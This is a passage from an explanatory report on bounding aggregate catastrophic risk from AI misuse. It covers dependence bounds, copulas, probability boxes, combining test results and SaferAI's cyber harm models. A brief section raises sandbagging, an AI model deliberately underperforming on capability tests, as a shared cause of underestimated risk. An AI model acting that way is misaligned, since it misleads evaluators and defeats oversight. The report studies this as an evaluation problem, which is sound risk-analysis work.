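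The ceiling on "both" does not improve in the main example either. B is the rarer catastrophe in both kinds of year, so the conditional ceilings are B's probabilities, 8% and 0.222%, and their weighted average is 1%. The average would be lower if the cause changed which catastrophe was rarer. If B's probability were 2% after a failure and 0.889% otherwise, its marginal probability would still be 1%, but A, at 0.556%, would be rarer in years without a failure. The ceiling on "both" would then be 10% × 2% + 90% × 0.556% = 0.7%.

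The fall from 1% to 0.12% therefore comes almost entirely from assuming conditional independence, not from naming the cause. A second cause, such as stolen weights, could make that assumption false. An analyst can add this cause to the table and condition on all four combinations, but each added cause requires more estimates that are hard to check. Analysts can at least check that the conditional probabilities average to the overall ones. If an expert gives A a 2% chance overall but a 30% chance after a failure that itself has a 10% chance, the figures conflict, because years with that failure would alone contribute 3%.

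Bernard, Rüschendorf and colleagues (2017), in *Risk bounds for factor models*, apply the same idea to losses of every size. The analyst specifies how each loss depends on a common factor but not how the losses depend on one another once the factor is given. For a cause Z and a limit s on total loss T,

P(T > s) ≤ Σ P(Z = z) × (ceiling on P(T > s) when Z = z).

Any ceiling that is valid within each kind of year can go on the right-hand side, including those from splitting, the dual bound and expected shortfall.

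### The nuclear industry's beta factor

A nuclear plant may have several identical backup pumps, and multiplying their failure probabilities is unsafe if one maintenance error can disable them all. The beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the mid-1970s, handles this with a single number. Let Q be the probability that one component fails. A share β of this probability comes from causes that disable every component at once, and the rest comes from independent failures. For n components,

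P(all fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ.

Suppose a developer has two safeguards against the same misuse, and each fails to stop 1% of attempts. If they are independent, 0.01% of attempts pass both. If 10% of each safeguard's failures are shared (β = 10%), the figure is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.108%, nearly 11 times as high. A third safeguard of the same kind would reduce it only to about 0.1%, because the shared failures remain. Spending on a different kind of safeguard, which lowers β, would probably help more.

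For channels with unequal probabilities, the model can be adjusted so that the shared event accounts for a share β of the rarer catastrophe. For A at 2%, B at 1% and β = 10%, the shared event has a probability of 0.1%, which leaves about 1.9% and 0.9% for separate catastrophes. Both catastrophes then happen in about 0.1% + 1.9% × 0.9% = 0.117% of years, almost the same as the 0.12% from conditioning. As β rises from 0 to 1, the probability of both catastrophes rises from its value under independence to 1%, the maximum possible under any dependence.

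Two models can give the same joint probability for a pair of channels but different ones for three. If a third channel, C, has a marginal probability of 0.5% and a probability of 4% after a safeguard failure, the conditional model gives all three catastrophes in the same year a probability of 10% × 15% × 8% × 4%, or about 0.005%. If the shared event in the beta-factor model causes all three, their joint probability is at least 0.1%, about 20 times as high. The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause is certain to produce every catastrophe, while the conditional model assumes that it only makes each one more likely. The conditional model seems closer to most misuse, because an attacker must still act after a safeguard fails.

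Nuclear engineers can estimate β from long records of pumps, valves and generators. Analysts of AI misuse have no comparable record, so a value borrowed from reactors would be little more than a guess. The model also cannot represent substitution, because β cannot be negative.

### Copulas

Most models of dependent losses in finance use a copula, a function that describes how losses move together separately from how large each one is. To build one, replace each loss Xᵢ with its rank Uᵢ = Fᵢ(Xᵢ), so that a loss at its 99% quantile becomes 0.99. The copula C is the joint distribution of these ranks. By Sklar's theorem, every joint distribution can be written as

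F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)).

If the marginals are continuous, exactly one copula satisfies this equation. For two channels, independence corresponds to C(u, v) = uv, perfect positive dependence to min(u, v), and perfect negative dependence to max(0, u + v − 1).

Analysts rarely know the whole copula, so they usually choose a family and fit a few parameters to data. The Gaussian family, for example, takes its dependence from the normal distribution. For two losses it has only one parameter, a correlation, and the fitted value mostly reflects ordinary years because they are far more common. The chosen family then determines how the model links the losses in extreme years, for which there may be no data.

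De Vecchi and colleagues constructed a hidden tail dependence that is very hard to detect in data. If it starts at the 99% quantiles of two losses, the correlation between their ranks is 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.03. Reliably distinguishing this from zero would take over 4,000 independent years of data, and a 30-year record has a 74% chance of containing none of the extreme years.

Even if an analyst measured the rank correlation exactly, a Gaussian copula fitted to it would predict that both losses fall in their worst 1% in about 0.012% of years. The true figure is 1%, about 80 times as high. The fitted model has the correct marginals and rank correlation, so the whole error comes from the choice of copula. Lux and Papapantoleon note that regulators know this choice can matter far more than an error in the correlations.

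One response is to calculate bounds as well as a fitted result. Aas (2014) did this for DNB, Norway's largest bank, using the rearrangement algorithm to bound its total economic capital, the reserve it holds against losses across the whole bank. Another is to trust a copula only approximately. Lux and Papapantoleon allow the true copula to differ from a reference copula C\* by at most δ at any point, so that

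C\*(u) − δ ≤ C(u) ≤ C\*(u) + δ,

together with the limits that hold for every copula.

They apply this to the largest of three losses with the tail (1 + x)⁻², using a reference copula with strong positive dependence. Without information about dependence, the 99% quantile of the largest loss is at most 16.4. The reference copula lowers this ceiling to 11.8 for δ = 0.001, 15.5 for δ = 0.005 and 16.2 for δ = 0.01. An error of 0.01 is as large as the entire 1% tail beyond the quantile. The reference copula therefore has to be accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point to lower the ceiling much, and sparse data on extreme years can hardly establish that accuracy.

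### What partial information buys

An analyst who does not trust a full copula may still know one fact about dependence. The table compares the upper bound on a high quantile of total loss with and without such a fact. The rows use different losses, so only the changes can be compared across rows.

| Information | Example | Ceiling without it | Ceiling with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation limit | 1,000 loans, with no pair's correlation above 0.1 | 1,000 defaults | 1,000 defaults | None |
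| Variance limit on the total | Ten invented channels, with the total's standard deviation at most $100 million | $2,000 million | $1,015 million | −49% |
| Known ordering | Two losses, one never larger than the other | 409 | 379 | −7% |
| Known extremes | Six losses, with the distribution of the largest in each group of three | 103.5 | 96.1 | −7% |

De Vecchi and colleagues use an example of 1,000 loans, each with a 1% chance of default. All 1,000 can default together in about one year in a thousand without any pair's correlation exceeding 0.1, so limiting correlation to 0.1 leaves the upper bound on the 99.9% quantile at 1,000 defaults. If defaults are independent in other years and a bank has seen no such extreme year, its records will suggest a quantile of only 20 defaults. The true quantile could be 50 times as high, and for very large portfolios the factor can exceed 100.

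De Vecchi and colleagues also cite earlier work finding that, for two losses, a correlation limit hardly affects the worst-case quantile. The worst case only depends on how the losses are paired in the most extreme years. In the remaining years, they can usually be paired in a way that keeps the overall correlation within the limit.

A correlation limit is more useful for the probability that two specific catastrophes coincide. If Aᵢ and Aⱼ have probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, and ρ is the correlation between two variables that equal 1 in years with the catastrophe and 0 in other years, then

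P(Aᵢ and Aⱼ) = pᵢpⱼ + ρ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)).

If two catastrophes have probabilities of 2% and 1%, capping their correlation ρ at 0.1 lowers the upper bound on the probability of both from 1% to 0.16%. In the safeguard example, the correlation is only 0.07, yet a double catastrophe is six times as likely as under independence, so small correlations between rare events are not negligible. Even perfect positive dependence gives these two catastrophes a correlation of only 0.70.

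Franke and Stolz argue that estimating a covariance takes far less data than estimating a copula, and they show how to include the covariance in the search for the worst-case quantile of two losses. Their main theorem requires both losses to have finite variance, which excludes the tail (1 + x)⁻². For tails too heavy for the theorem, they cap the product of the two losses and use its average instead of the covariance.

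**Variance.** A limit on the variance of the total constrains all the channels at once. Suppose the total has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and is at least t in 1% of years, where t is above μ. Those years contribute at least 0.01(t − μ)² to the variance. The other 99% must average at least (t − μ)/99 below the mean to balance them, which adds at least 0.99((t − μ)/99)². Together these come to (t − μ)²/99, so

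t ≤ μ + σ√99 ≈ μ + 9.95σ.

In the table's example, each of ten channels causes a $200 million loss in 1% of years and no loss otherwise. The mean total loss is $20 million, and the expected shortfalls add up to $2,000 million. If the standard deviation of the total is at most $100 million, the new ceiling is 20 + 9.95 × 100 = $1,015 million. The standard deviation would be $63 million under independence and $199 million under perfect positive dependence. At $199 million, knowing the standard deviation no longer lowers the ceiling below the $2,000 million given by the expected shortfalls.

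Vanduffel, Bernard and Ludger Rüschendorf extended the rearrangement algorithm to include a known variance and applied it to models of credit portfolios. For misuse, the variance is hard to estimate. If total harm is otherwise steady, a $2 billion year that occurs once in a thousand years gives it a standard deviation of about $63 million, yet there is a 90% chance that a century of records would include no such year. A variance estimated from quiet years can therefore produce a ceiling that is too low. A limit based on how harm arises, such as a cap on how many targets one group can attack, would be more trustworthy.

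*Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty and an Order Constraint* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2021) studies two losses, X and Y, where X is never larger than Y. Its example is a flood that damages a building's upper floors only after badly damaging the lower ones. The constraint helps bound the total because the unconstrained worst case pairs the largest X with a small Y, which the ordering forbids.

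For P(X > x) = 1/x and P(Y > y) = 2/y, the highest possible 99% quantile of the total is 400 with the ordering and about 583 without it. Perfect positive dependence, which the ordering allows, gives 300. The table's figures come from another of their examples, where the losses have means of 50 and 60 and the result is an average of the quantiles from 95% to 99.5%. The range shrinks by 83%, from 262–409 to 354–379, mostly because the lower end rises. The upper end, which matters for setting a safety limit, falls by only 7%.

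When Chen and colleagues applied the method to hospital costs for groups of 50 women and 50 men, the range narrowed by more than 69%, but they call the ordering assumption strong. It helps most when the losses are of similar size, which is also when it is hardest to justify. Knowing that one harm triggers another is not enough to justify it, because a cheap break-in can lead to an expensive lawsuit. For catastrophes, however, it is enough to know that one can happen only when the other does. If A happens in 2% of years, B happens in 1%, and B can happen only in years when A does, then both happen in exactly 1% of years and at least one happens in exactly 2%.

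**Extremes.** An analyst may know the distribution of the largest loss in a group, perhaps because a register records only the worst incident each year. Lux and Papapantoleon divide six losses with the tail (1 + x)⁻² into two groups of three and assume that the distribution of each group's largest loss is known. The upper bound on the total's 99% quantile falls to 96.1 when dependence within the groups is strong (a correlation parameter of 0.9) and to 107.8 when it is weaker (0.7). They report that the range between the lower and upper bounds narrows by 22.0% and 12.5%, respectively.

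Those percentages overstate the benefit because they are measured against an upper bound of 114.0, the sum of the six expected shortfalls. Without any information about dependence, the exact formula for identical losses already gives a worst case of √12,000 − 6, or about 103.5. The first upper bound is 7% lower than that, and the second is no improvement. The information does raise the lower end of the range, from 4.9 to 11.0 in the first case and 12.4 in the second.

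Ruling out substitution might seem to be worth more than any of these facts, but it barely changes the ceiling. Suppose an analyst knows only that two losses are at least as likely to be small together as they would be under independence. The improved standard bounds that Lux and Papapantoleon describe then give, for any u,

P(X + Y > s) ≤ 1 − P(X ≤ u) P(Y ≤ s − u).

The right-hand side equals the sum of the two tail probabilities minus their product, which is tiny for rare losses. With the tail (1 + x)⁻², the ceiling on the 99% quantile falls only from 26.28 to 26.25.

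Evidence of strong positive dependence lowers the ceiling much more. Suppose that whenever one of these losses exceeds a given high amount, there is at least a 50% chance that the other does too. The probability that at least one exceeds s/2 is then at most 1.5 times the probability for a single loss, rather than twice, and the ceiling falls to 22.5. If the chance were 100%, the ceiling would be 18, the value under perfect positive dependence. Evidence that channels share a powerful common cause can therefore lower the ceiling on a quantile, even though such a cause makes extreme losses in both channels more likely.

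This approach works less well as the number of channels grows. *VaR bounds with two sided dependence information* (2017) reports that one-sided information, such as a minimum degree of positive dependence, gives reasonably narrow bounds when the dependence is strong or there are few losses. With many losses, the bounds often remain too wide to be useful.

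## Uncertain estimates that rest on the same evidence

The bounds so far assume that each channel's marginal distribution is known. In practice it is an estimate, and an expert can often justify only a range. For example, an expert might put the annual probability of a catastrophe at 1% to 4% in channel A, 0.5% to 2% in B, and 0.1% to 1.5% in C.

The Boole and Fréchet formulas still work, because none of their results falls when one of the separate probabilities rises. The analyst puts the upper ends of the ranges into the ceilings and the lower ends into the floors. The probability of at least one catastrophe in a year is then between 1% and 7.5%, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the point estimates used earlier. Even the average number of catastrophes a year, which dependence cannot affect, could now be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.075.

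### Adding two probability boxes

For losses of varying size, the analyst needs a range at every size. A probability box, or p-box, consists of a lower curve L and an upper curve U with

L(x) ≤ P(X ≤ x) ≤ U(x) for every x.

Any distribution between the two curves is allowed. U is the optimistic curve, because a high value of P(X ≤ x) means the loss seldom exceeds x. A p-box can be built from very little information. For instance, if only the mean of a loss is known, Markov's inequality gives the lower curve.

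Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, give the rule for adding two boxes without assuming anything about dependence:

P(X + Y ≤ z) ≥ the highest value of L_X(x) + L_Y(z − x) − 1, or 0 if that is negative

P(X + Y ≤ z) ≤ the lowest value of U_X(x) + U_Y(z − x), or 1 if that is greater

where x can be any number. The first line is the splitting rule for two channels, applied to the pessimistic curves. The second uses the union bound again, since the total can be at most z only if X is at most x or Y is at most z − x. Both lines require a search over infinitely many values of x, for which Downs and Williamson (1990), in *Probabilistic arithmetic. I*, provided numerical methods. Ferson and colleagues also worked through an example with a linear program and got identical bounds.

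In a small invented example, each of two channels causes a yearly loss of $0, $1 billion, $2 billion or $3 billion:

| Probability that the loss exceeds | Channel X | Channel Y |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% to 10% | 3% to 6% |
| $1 billion | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 2% |
| $2 billion | 0.2% to 1% | 0.1% to 0.5% |

To bound the probability that the total exceeds $2 billion, the analyst tries the three useful splits with the upper figures. The sums are 10% + 0.5% = 10.5%, 3% + 2% = 5% and 1% + 6% = 7%, and the ceiling is the smallest of these, 5%. The floor is 0.2%, because the total exceeds $2 billion whenever X alone does.

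Part of that range comes from the marginals and part from the dependence:

| Marginals | If the channels are independent | Under any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| All at their lowest | 0.34% | 0.2% to 1.5% |
| All at their highest | 1.7% | 1% to 5% |

An analyst who learned that the channels were independent would still have a fivefold range, from 0.34% to 1.7%. In this example, better marginal estimates and better knowledge of dependence would help about equally.

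The ceiling of 5% is sharp, but the worst case for one limit may not be the worst case for another, as in the earlier example of two $1 billion losses. Here no joint distribution reaches the ceilings at both $2 billion and $5 billion, so the box for the total includes distributions that no joint distribution could produce. With three or more channels, an analyst can add the boxes one at a time, but this is equivalent to finding the best split, and the resulting bound may not be sharp.

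Ferson and colleagues note that dependence usually stops mattering when one of the quantities is known only to lie within a range. If X is known only to lie between $0.2 billion and $1 billion, the total lies between Y + $0.2 billion and Y + $1 billion whatever the dependence, and knowing the dependence would not narrow this range. They warn that this result does not extend to an event whose probability is known only as an interval. Most estimates of catastrophic misuse are of this kind, so analysts can rarely use the shortcut for them.

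### Confidence in several limits at once

A 95% upper confidence limit comes from a procedure that yields a number below the true value in at most 5% of repeated experiments. If an analyst has one such limit for each of three channels, then by the union bound the probability that at least one is too low is at most 15%. All three limits therefore hold together with at least 85% confidence, however their errors depend on each other. This figure would rise to 0.95³ = 85.7% if the errors were independent, and to 95% if they always coincided.

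Suppose testers try 100 times to get past the safeguard in each channel, and the safeguard never fails. If the trials within a channel are independent and the safeguard fails with probability p, a clean record has probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the p that makes this 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%.

The three limits add up to 8.85%, so with at least 85% confidence, the probability that at least one safeguard fails when an attacker tries each of them once is at most 8.85%. For 95% confidence overall, the analyst can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the limits, so that each is too low with probability at most 1⅔%. Each limit then rises to 1 − (0.05/3)^(1/100) = 4.01%, and the sum rises to 12.0%.

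These figures apply when the testers report a limit for every channel whatever the trials show. A developer can do better by committing in advance to claim that the sum is at most 8.85% if all three records are clean, and to claim nothing otherwise. The claim can be false only if some channel's true failure rate exceeds 2.95%, and such a channel produces a clean record less than 5% of the time. The developer can therefore attach 95% confidence to the 8.85% limit, but cannot claim any limit if even one trial fails.

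If the trials were also known to be independent *between* channels, the limit on the sum would fall much further, to 3 × (1 − 0.05^(1/300)) = 2.98% at 95% confidence, about a quarter of the 12.0%.

Independence between trials *within* a channel matters even more, and testers can easily lose it. If the 100 trials are ten prompts, each reworded ten times, and all versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, the channel has only ten independent trials, and its 95% limit is 25.9% instead of 2.95%.

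### Combining tests of one hypothesis

Evaluators may run several tests of one hypothesis, such as "this model gives attackers no help", and want to combine the results. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true. Tests that share participants or tasks are dependent, usually in an unknown way.

Twice the average of several p-values is itself a valid p-value, however the p-values depend on one another. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) credits Rüschendorf (1982) with the first proof of the underlying result, and Vovk and Wang returned to the subject in *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012). The reasoning resembles that behind the expected-shortfall ceiling. Suppose the hypothesis is true and each p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Let w be the probability that their average is at most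 a. Over any set of cases with total probability w, each p-value has a mean of at least w/2, because the mean is smallest when the set contains that p-value's lowest values, which run from 0 to w. In the cases where the average of the p-values is at most a, the mean of that average is therefore at least w/2 and at most a, so w ≤ 2a.

Doubling the average p-value of three tests that each have a p-value of 0.02 gives a combined value of 0.04. The union bound, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, gives 0.06. Fisher's method, which assumes independence, gives about 0.0007, so wrongly assuming independence could make the combined p-value about 60 times smaller than is justified without that assumption. Averaging works badly when only one test is decisive. For p-values of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.5, it gives 0.53, while the union bound gives 0.003. Evaluators have to choose the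 rule before they see the results.

E-values are simpler to combine. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however dependent they are, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. By Markov's inequality, an e-value is 20 or more with probability at most 5% if the hypothesis is true. E-values of 30, 20 and 16 average 22, which is enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. Their product is 9,600, but the product is not generally an e-value when the tests are dependent.

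### When every estimate has the same flaw

These methods allow sampling errors to coincide, but they do not protect against a flaw that invalidates all the limits or p-values at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the testers never drew out the model's full ability, in which case their clean records are uninformative. The confidence that all three 95% limits hold then falls from 85% to 90% × 85% = 76.5%, and more trials of the same kind cannot raise the guarantee above 90%.

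Identifying the shared flaw still helps, because the analyst then counts it only once. If the analyst instead included the same doubt in each limit separately, each of the three limits would have 85.5% confidence, and the union bound would guarantee only 1 − 3 × 14.5% = 56.5% confidence that all three hold.

Published estimates share a good deal of evidence. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the research organisation SaferAI's methodology to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect on one of them, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, the team prompted a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert then reviewed all the model's estimates for plausibility.

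Every estimate of AI's effect also relies on one of two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 tasks. Neither directly tests some skills that attackers need, such as deceiving people, so the estimators had to extrapolate. If success on these tasks is a poor guide to real attacks, the estimates for all nine scenarios are probably wrong in the same direction.

Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, so comparing their estimates gives some indication of how large a shared error could be. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues report that the resulting estimates of the increase in total risk can differ by more than a factor of ten. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth.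 If the simulated experts underestimate the risk, they probably underestimate it in the other eight scenarios too, and adding the scenarios would not average the error out.

### Drawing from one expert at a time

SaferAI's methodology accounts for one kind of shared error. An expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often, and mixing that expert's figures with a colleague's would lose the link between the two estimates. The modellers therefore pick one expert at random, with equal probability, in each run of the simulation and draw every factor from that expert's distributions. Over many runs, the results form a mixture of the experts' complete views.

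Suppose one expert expects 100 attempts a year with a 10% success rate, and another expects 10 attempts with a 1% success rate. Drawing both numbers from the same randomly chosen expert gives either 10 successes or 0.1, with an average of 5.05. Choosing an expert separately for each number also produces combinations that neither expert believes, and the average falls to 3.03.

The same precaution matters when an analyst adds up harm across channels. Suppose one expert puts expected harm at $30 million in each of three channels and another puts it at $10 million in each. If the analyst picks one expert at random for each run and uses all three of that expert's figures, the total is $90 million in half of the runs, compared with only an eighth if the analyst picks an expert separately for each channel. The average total is $60 million either way. If the cyber and biology teams have no expert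 in common, the analyst can't take the figures for both channels from the same expert, and has to treat the dependence between the teams' errors as unknown too.

If both experts in the first example relied on the same misleading benchmark, and each stated half the success rate they would otherwise have given, the simulation would produce 5 successes or 0.05 instead of 10 or 0.1. Every run would be too low by a factor of two, but the experts' disagreement would not show this, because the ratio between their estimates would be unchanged. Drawing from one expert at a time preserves the correlations within each expert's views, but it cannot reveal a mistake that all the experts make.

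More experts would not solve this. If the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ and equal variance, the average of n experts is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For ρ = 0.5, nine experts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more would never bring the equivalent number above 2. SaferAI's mixture keeps the experts' full spread instead of narrowing it by averaging, so it might happen to cover a moderate shared error. But that spread depends on how much the experts disagree, and the simulated experts disagreed less than the human ones.

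Even if an expert states wider ranges to allow for a flawed benchmark, a simulation that draws factors independently may understate average harm. Suppose the expert sees a 10% chance that the benchmark understates the model's ability, and that three factors would then each be twice as high. Harm would be eight times as high with 10% probability, which raises its average by 70%. If the simulation draws the three factors independently within that expert's ranges, they all double in only 0.1% of runs, and the average rises by 33%.

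Checks based on agreement also miss shared errors. Murray and colleagues measured whether each human expert gave wider ranges for estimates further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, but the team noted that all the experts might be far from the true value. In an earlier check, described in the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities and sent all twelve to a reviewer, after warning him that some might be false. He objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging about errors that contradict a reviewer's knowledge, but it is little evidence that a reviewer would catch errors he shares.

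The methodology paper proposes representing the shared error explicitly. Testers might fail to draw out an AI model's abilities, or the model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would be a "massive common cause" of underestimated risk across all the models, and Murray and colleagues expect its probability to matter more than any other parameter.

An analyst can account for the possibility that the tests were inadequate by conditioning on it, as with a safeguard failure. Suppose the probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0.5% for channels A, B and C are correct if the tests were adequate, but there is a 20% chance that they were not and that each true probability is five times as high. The upper bound on the probability of at least one catastrophe becomes 80% × 3.5% + 20% × 17.5% = 6.3%, nearly double the original 3.5%. The 20% and the factor of five are also judgements,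 but stating them explicitly lets others dispute them.

Better evidence has to come from outside the shared sources. Murray and colleagues suggest registering predictions before uplift studies, experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI. A failed prediction in one channel would also be evidence about the others. If a study showed that weak testing had made the cyber estimates five times too low, an analyst should raise the 20% for any biological estimate that relied on similar tests.

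## Adding up cyber misuse

The expected total harm from several kinds of attack is the sum of their expected harms, whatever their dependence. In SaferAI's nine cyber models of December 2025, Murray and colleagues estimate the expected damage per year in US dollars for each kind of attack. These estimates should be easy to add, but the body of the report doesn't give a total. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues published a total of $67.9 billion a year in additional harm if the public can use a highly capable model, based on inputs they chose for illustration.

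### Nine models and no total

The nine models cover phishing by amateurs, data theft with bought passwords, brokers who steal and sell access to networks, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small firms and against large ones, sabotage of small and of large infrastructure sites, and espionage by the most capable states. The team combined types of attacker, target and method, and kept combinations that were realistic, historically common and likely to become more harmful with AI. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. To estimate the probability of success, the team splits an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 tactics such as gaining initial access and moving through a network.

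Consulting experts in this much detail is slow. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For ransomware against small firms alone, each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and then revise them after a group discussion. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay within that range. The team fitted a distribution to each estimate and simulated yearly harm with no useful AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with an AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks.

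At the late-2025 level, expected harm was above the no-AI baseline in seven models, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. It was below the baseline for espionage and for ransomware against large firms. Those two decreases may be partly artefacts. The language model used in place of human experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but its ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than the skewed baseline ranges, which by itself lowers the average. No single factor explained the increases across the models. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

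They agree that anyone deciding whether to deploy an AI system would want a total. But they often narrowed a scenario to estimate it more accurately, and covering much more of cyber risk this way would take many more models. The sum of the nine scenarios' estimates would therefore be only a lower bound on total cyber harm. It would not even be a lower bound on the *increase* due to AI, because AI might reduce harm outside those scenarios.

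A sum would also need categories that do not overlap. The access-broker model includes the cost of ransomware attacks that use the stolen logins, and a ransomware model could count the same attacks again. The two ransomware models are defined to start with a flaw in a public-facing application, not a bought login, so applying the definitions strictly might prevent double counting, but only if the loss data recorded how each attacker got in. Murray and colleagues suggest chaining the models in future, so that one model's output becomes another's input.

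The report expresses most of its results as multiples of baseline harm, and a simple average of these multiples doesn't give the change in total harm. Suppose harm triples in a scenario with a baseline of $1 billion and falls by 10% in one with a baseline of $9 billion. Total harm rises from $10 billion to $11.1 billion, or by 11%, but the average of the two multiples is 1.95, which would imply a 95% rise.

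### Independence inside the models

When an attacker can reach a goal by several routes, SaferAI's methodology assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently. If each route rarely works, this assumption can't make the estimate much too low, because the result is already close to the union bound. But it can make the estimate too high. If two routes each work 1% of the time and always succeed together, the attacker's chance of success is 1%, but assuming independence gives about 2%.

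An estimate can also be too low because experts estimate each step's probability given success in only the previous step, rather than in all earlier steps. The product of these estimates is exact if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones, but otherwise it can be wrong. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass steps 1 and 3, the other half fail both, and everyone who tries step 2 passes it. If all attackers try every step, the three estimates are 50%, 100% and 50%. Their product is 25%, but 50% of attackers pass all three steps. If only those who pass step 1 can try step 2, the third estimate becomes 100% and the product is correct.

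In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues represent a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, as a common "parent" that influences several steps. They mention copulas as an option when the cause can't be identified, but leave them out for simplicity. They therefore treat steps or routes with an unidentified common cause as independent.

They also acknowledge that they do not measure the covariance between the number of attackers and the probability of success, although better odds would presumably attract more attackers. There is a simple limit on the resulting error. Let c be a factor's standard deviation divided by its mean, and ρ the correlation between the number of attackers N and the success probability S. Then

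E[NS] = E[N] E[S] (1 + ρ c_N c_S).

Because ρ is at most 1, multiplying the averages understates expected successes by a factor of at most 1 + c_N c_S. The true figure is at most 25% higher if both standard deviations are half their means, and could be double if they equal their means. Drawing all factors from one expert at a time, at one level of AI ability, already captures part of the covariance, so the formula should use only the remaining variation.

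The warning about tail risk is the most important one for anyone setting a limit. According to its abstract, the methodology paper offers claims about the probability that annual cyber damage exceeds a given sum, but its simulation produces a distribution of *expected* annual damage. The spread of that distribution comes from the experts' uncertainty about the average, not from variation between good and bad years. Suppose every expert were certain that a $10 billion attack had a 1% chance of happening each year and that nothing else could happen. Expected damage would be $100 million in every run, so the simulated probability of damage exceeding $1 billion would be zero, even though the real probability would be 1%.

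Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate total risk if losses have fat tails, and recommend modelling the tails separately. They also fit damage per attack with a distribution that has a fixed maximum, which adds to the difficulty.

### How $67.9 billion comes about

Anterola and colleagues divide the estimated $500 billion a year that cybercrime costs the world among ten pathways. They group the pathways into five tiers of attacker, from low-skill criminals to national-level operations. For each pathway,

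added harm = q × N₀ × P × H,

where N₀ is the number of attempts a year without AI, q is the proportional increase in attempts due to AI, P is the success rate of the extra attempts, and H is the average harm per success. Multiplying q by N₀ gives the second column of the table:

| Pathway | Extra attempts a year | Success rate | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
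| Commodity malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, small firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large enterprises | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft, large enterprises | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Unknown flaws used on hardened targets | 125 | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |
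| Supply-chain compromise | 35 | 1% | $500 million | $0.18 billion |
| Critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.007 billion |
| National-scale compromise | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $0.002 billion |

The first four rows, the low-skill pathways, contribute $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total. Altogether, the table implies about 2.4 million extra successful attacks a year, with an average cost of about $29,000.

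Dependence between the pathways does not affect this sum of expected values, so all the uncertainty comes from the inputs. The $500 billion baseline has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, which gives a range of $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion for the total. By comparison, victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, a figure that Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound. Because they adjusted the ten baseline rows to add up to $500 billion, they describe the dominance of low-skill attacks as a modelling choice, not a finding.

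They also say that the model already includes a gain in success rates, but the table applies this gain only to the new attempts. In the first six pathways, the success rates without AI are 10%, 10%, 17%, 20%, 50% and 50%. If existing attackers also reached the table's rates, they would cause another $96.5 billion of harm a year, bringing the total to about $164 billion.

### What a newer model would change

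The calibration dates from June 2026 and uses Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released that April, so it is already behind the strongest systems. Only one part of the calculation depends on a test of the model. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and Anterola and colleagues use this 60% as the success rate for both large-enterprise pathways. An earlier evaluation found 3 successes in 10, which would give a total of $58.9 billion. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's April model, succeeded in 2 of 10, which would give $55.9 billion.

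The total would rise 18%, to $79.9 billion, if a newer model completed every run, and would fall to $49.9 billion if it completed none. Better test results would therefore have little effect on the total, because most of it comes from pathways that no evaluation covers.

A greater change could come from the number of attempts. If AI agents can run attacks at machine speed without people, the number of attacks might depend on computing power instead of the number of criminals. Anterola and colleagues raise this possibility, but their formula treats extra attempts as a fixed share of existing ones. Doubling q in every pathway would double the total. Measuring how many attacks one group can run at once would therefore be more informative than another test of whether a model can finish a single attack.

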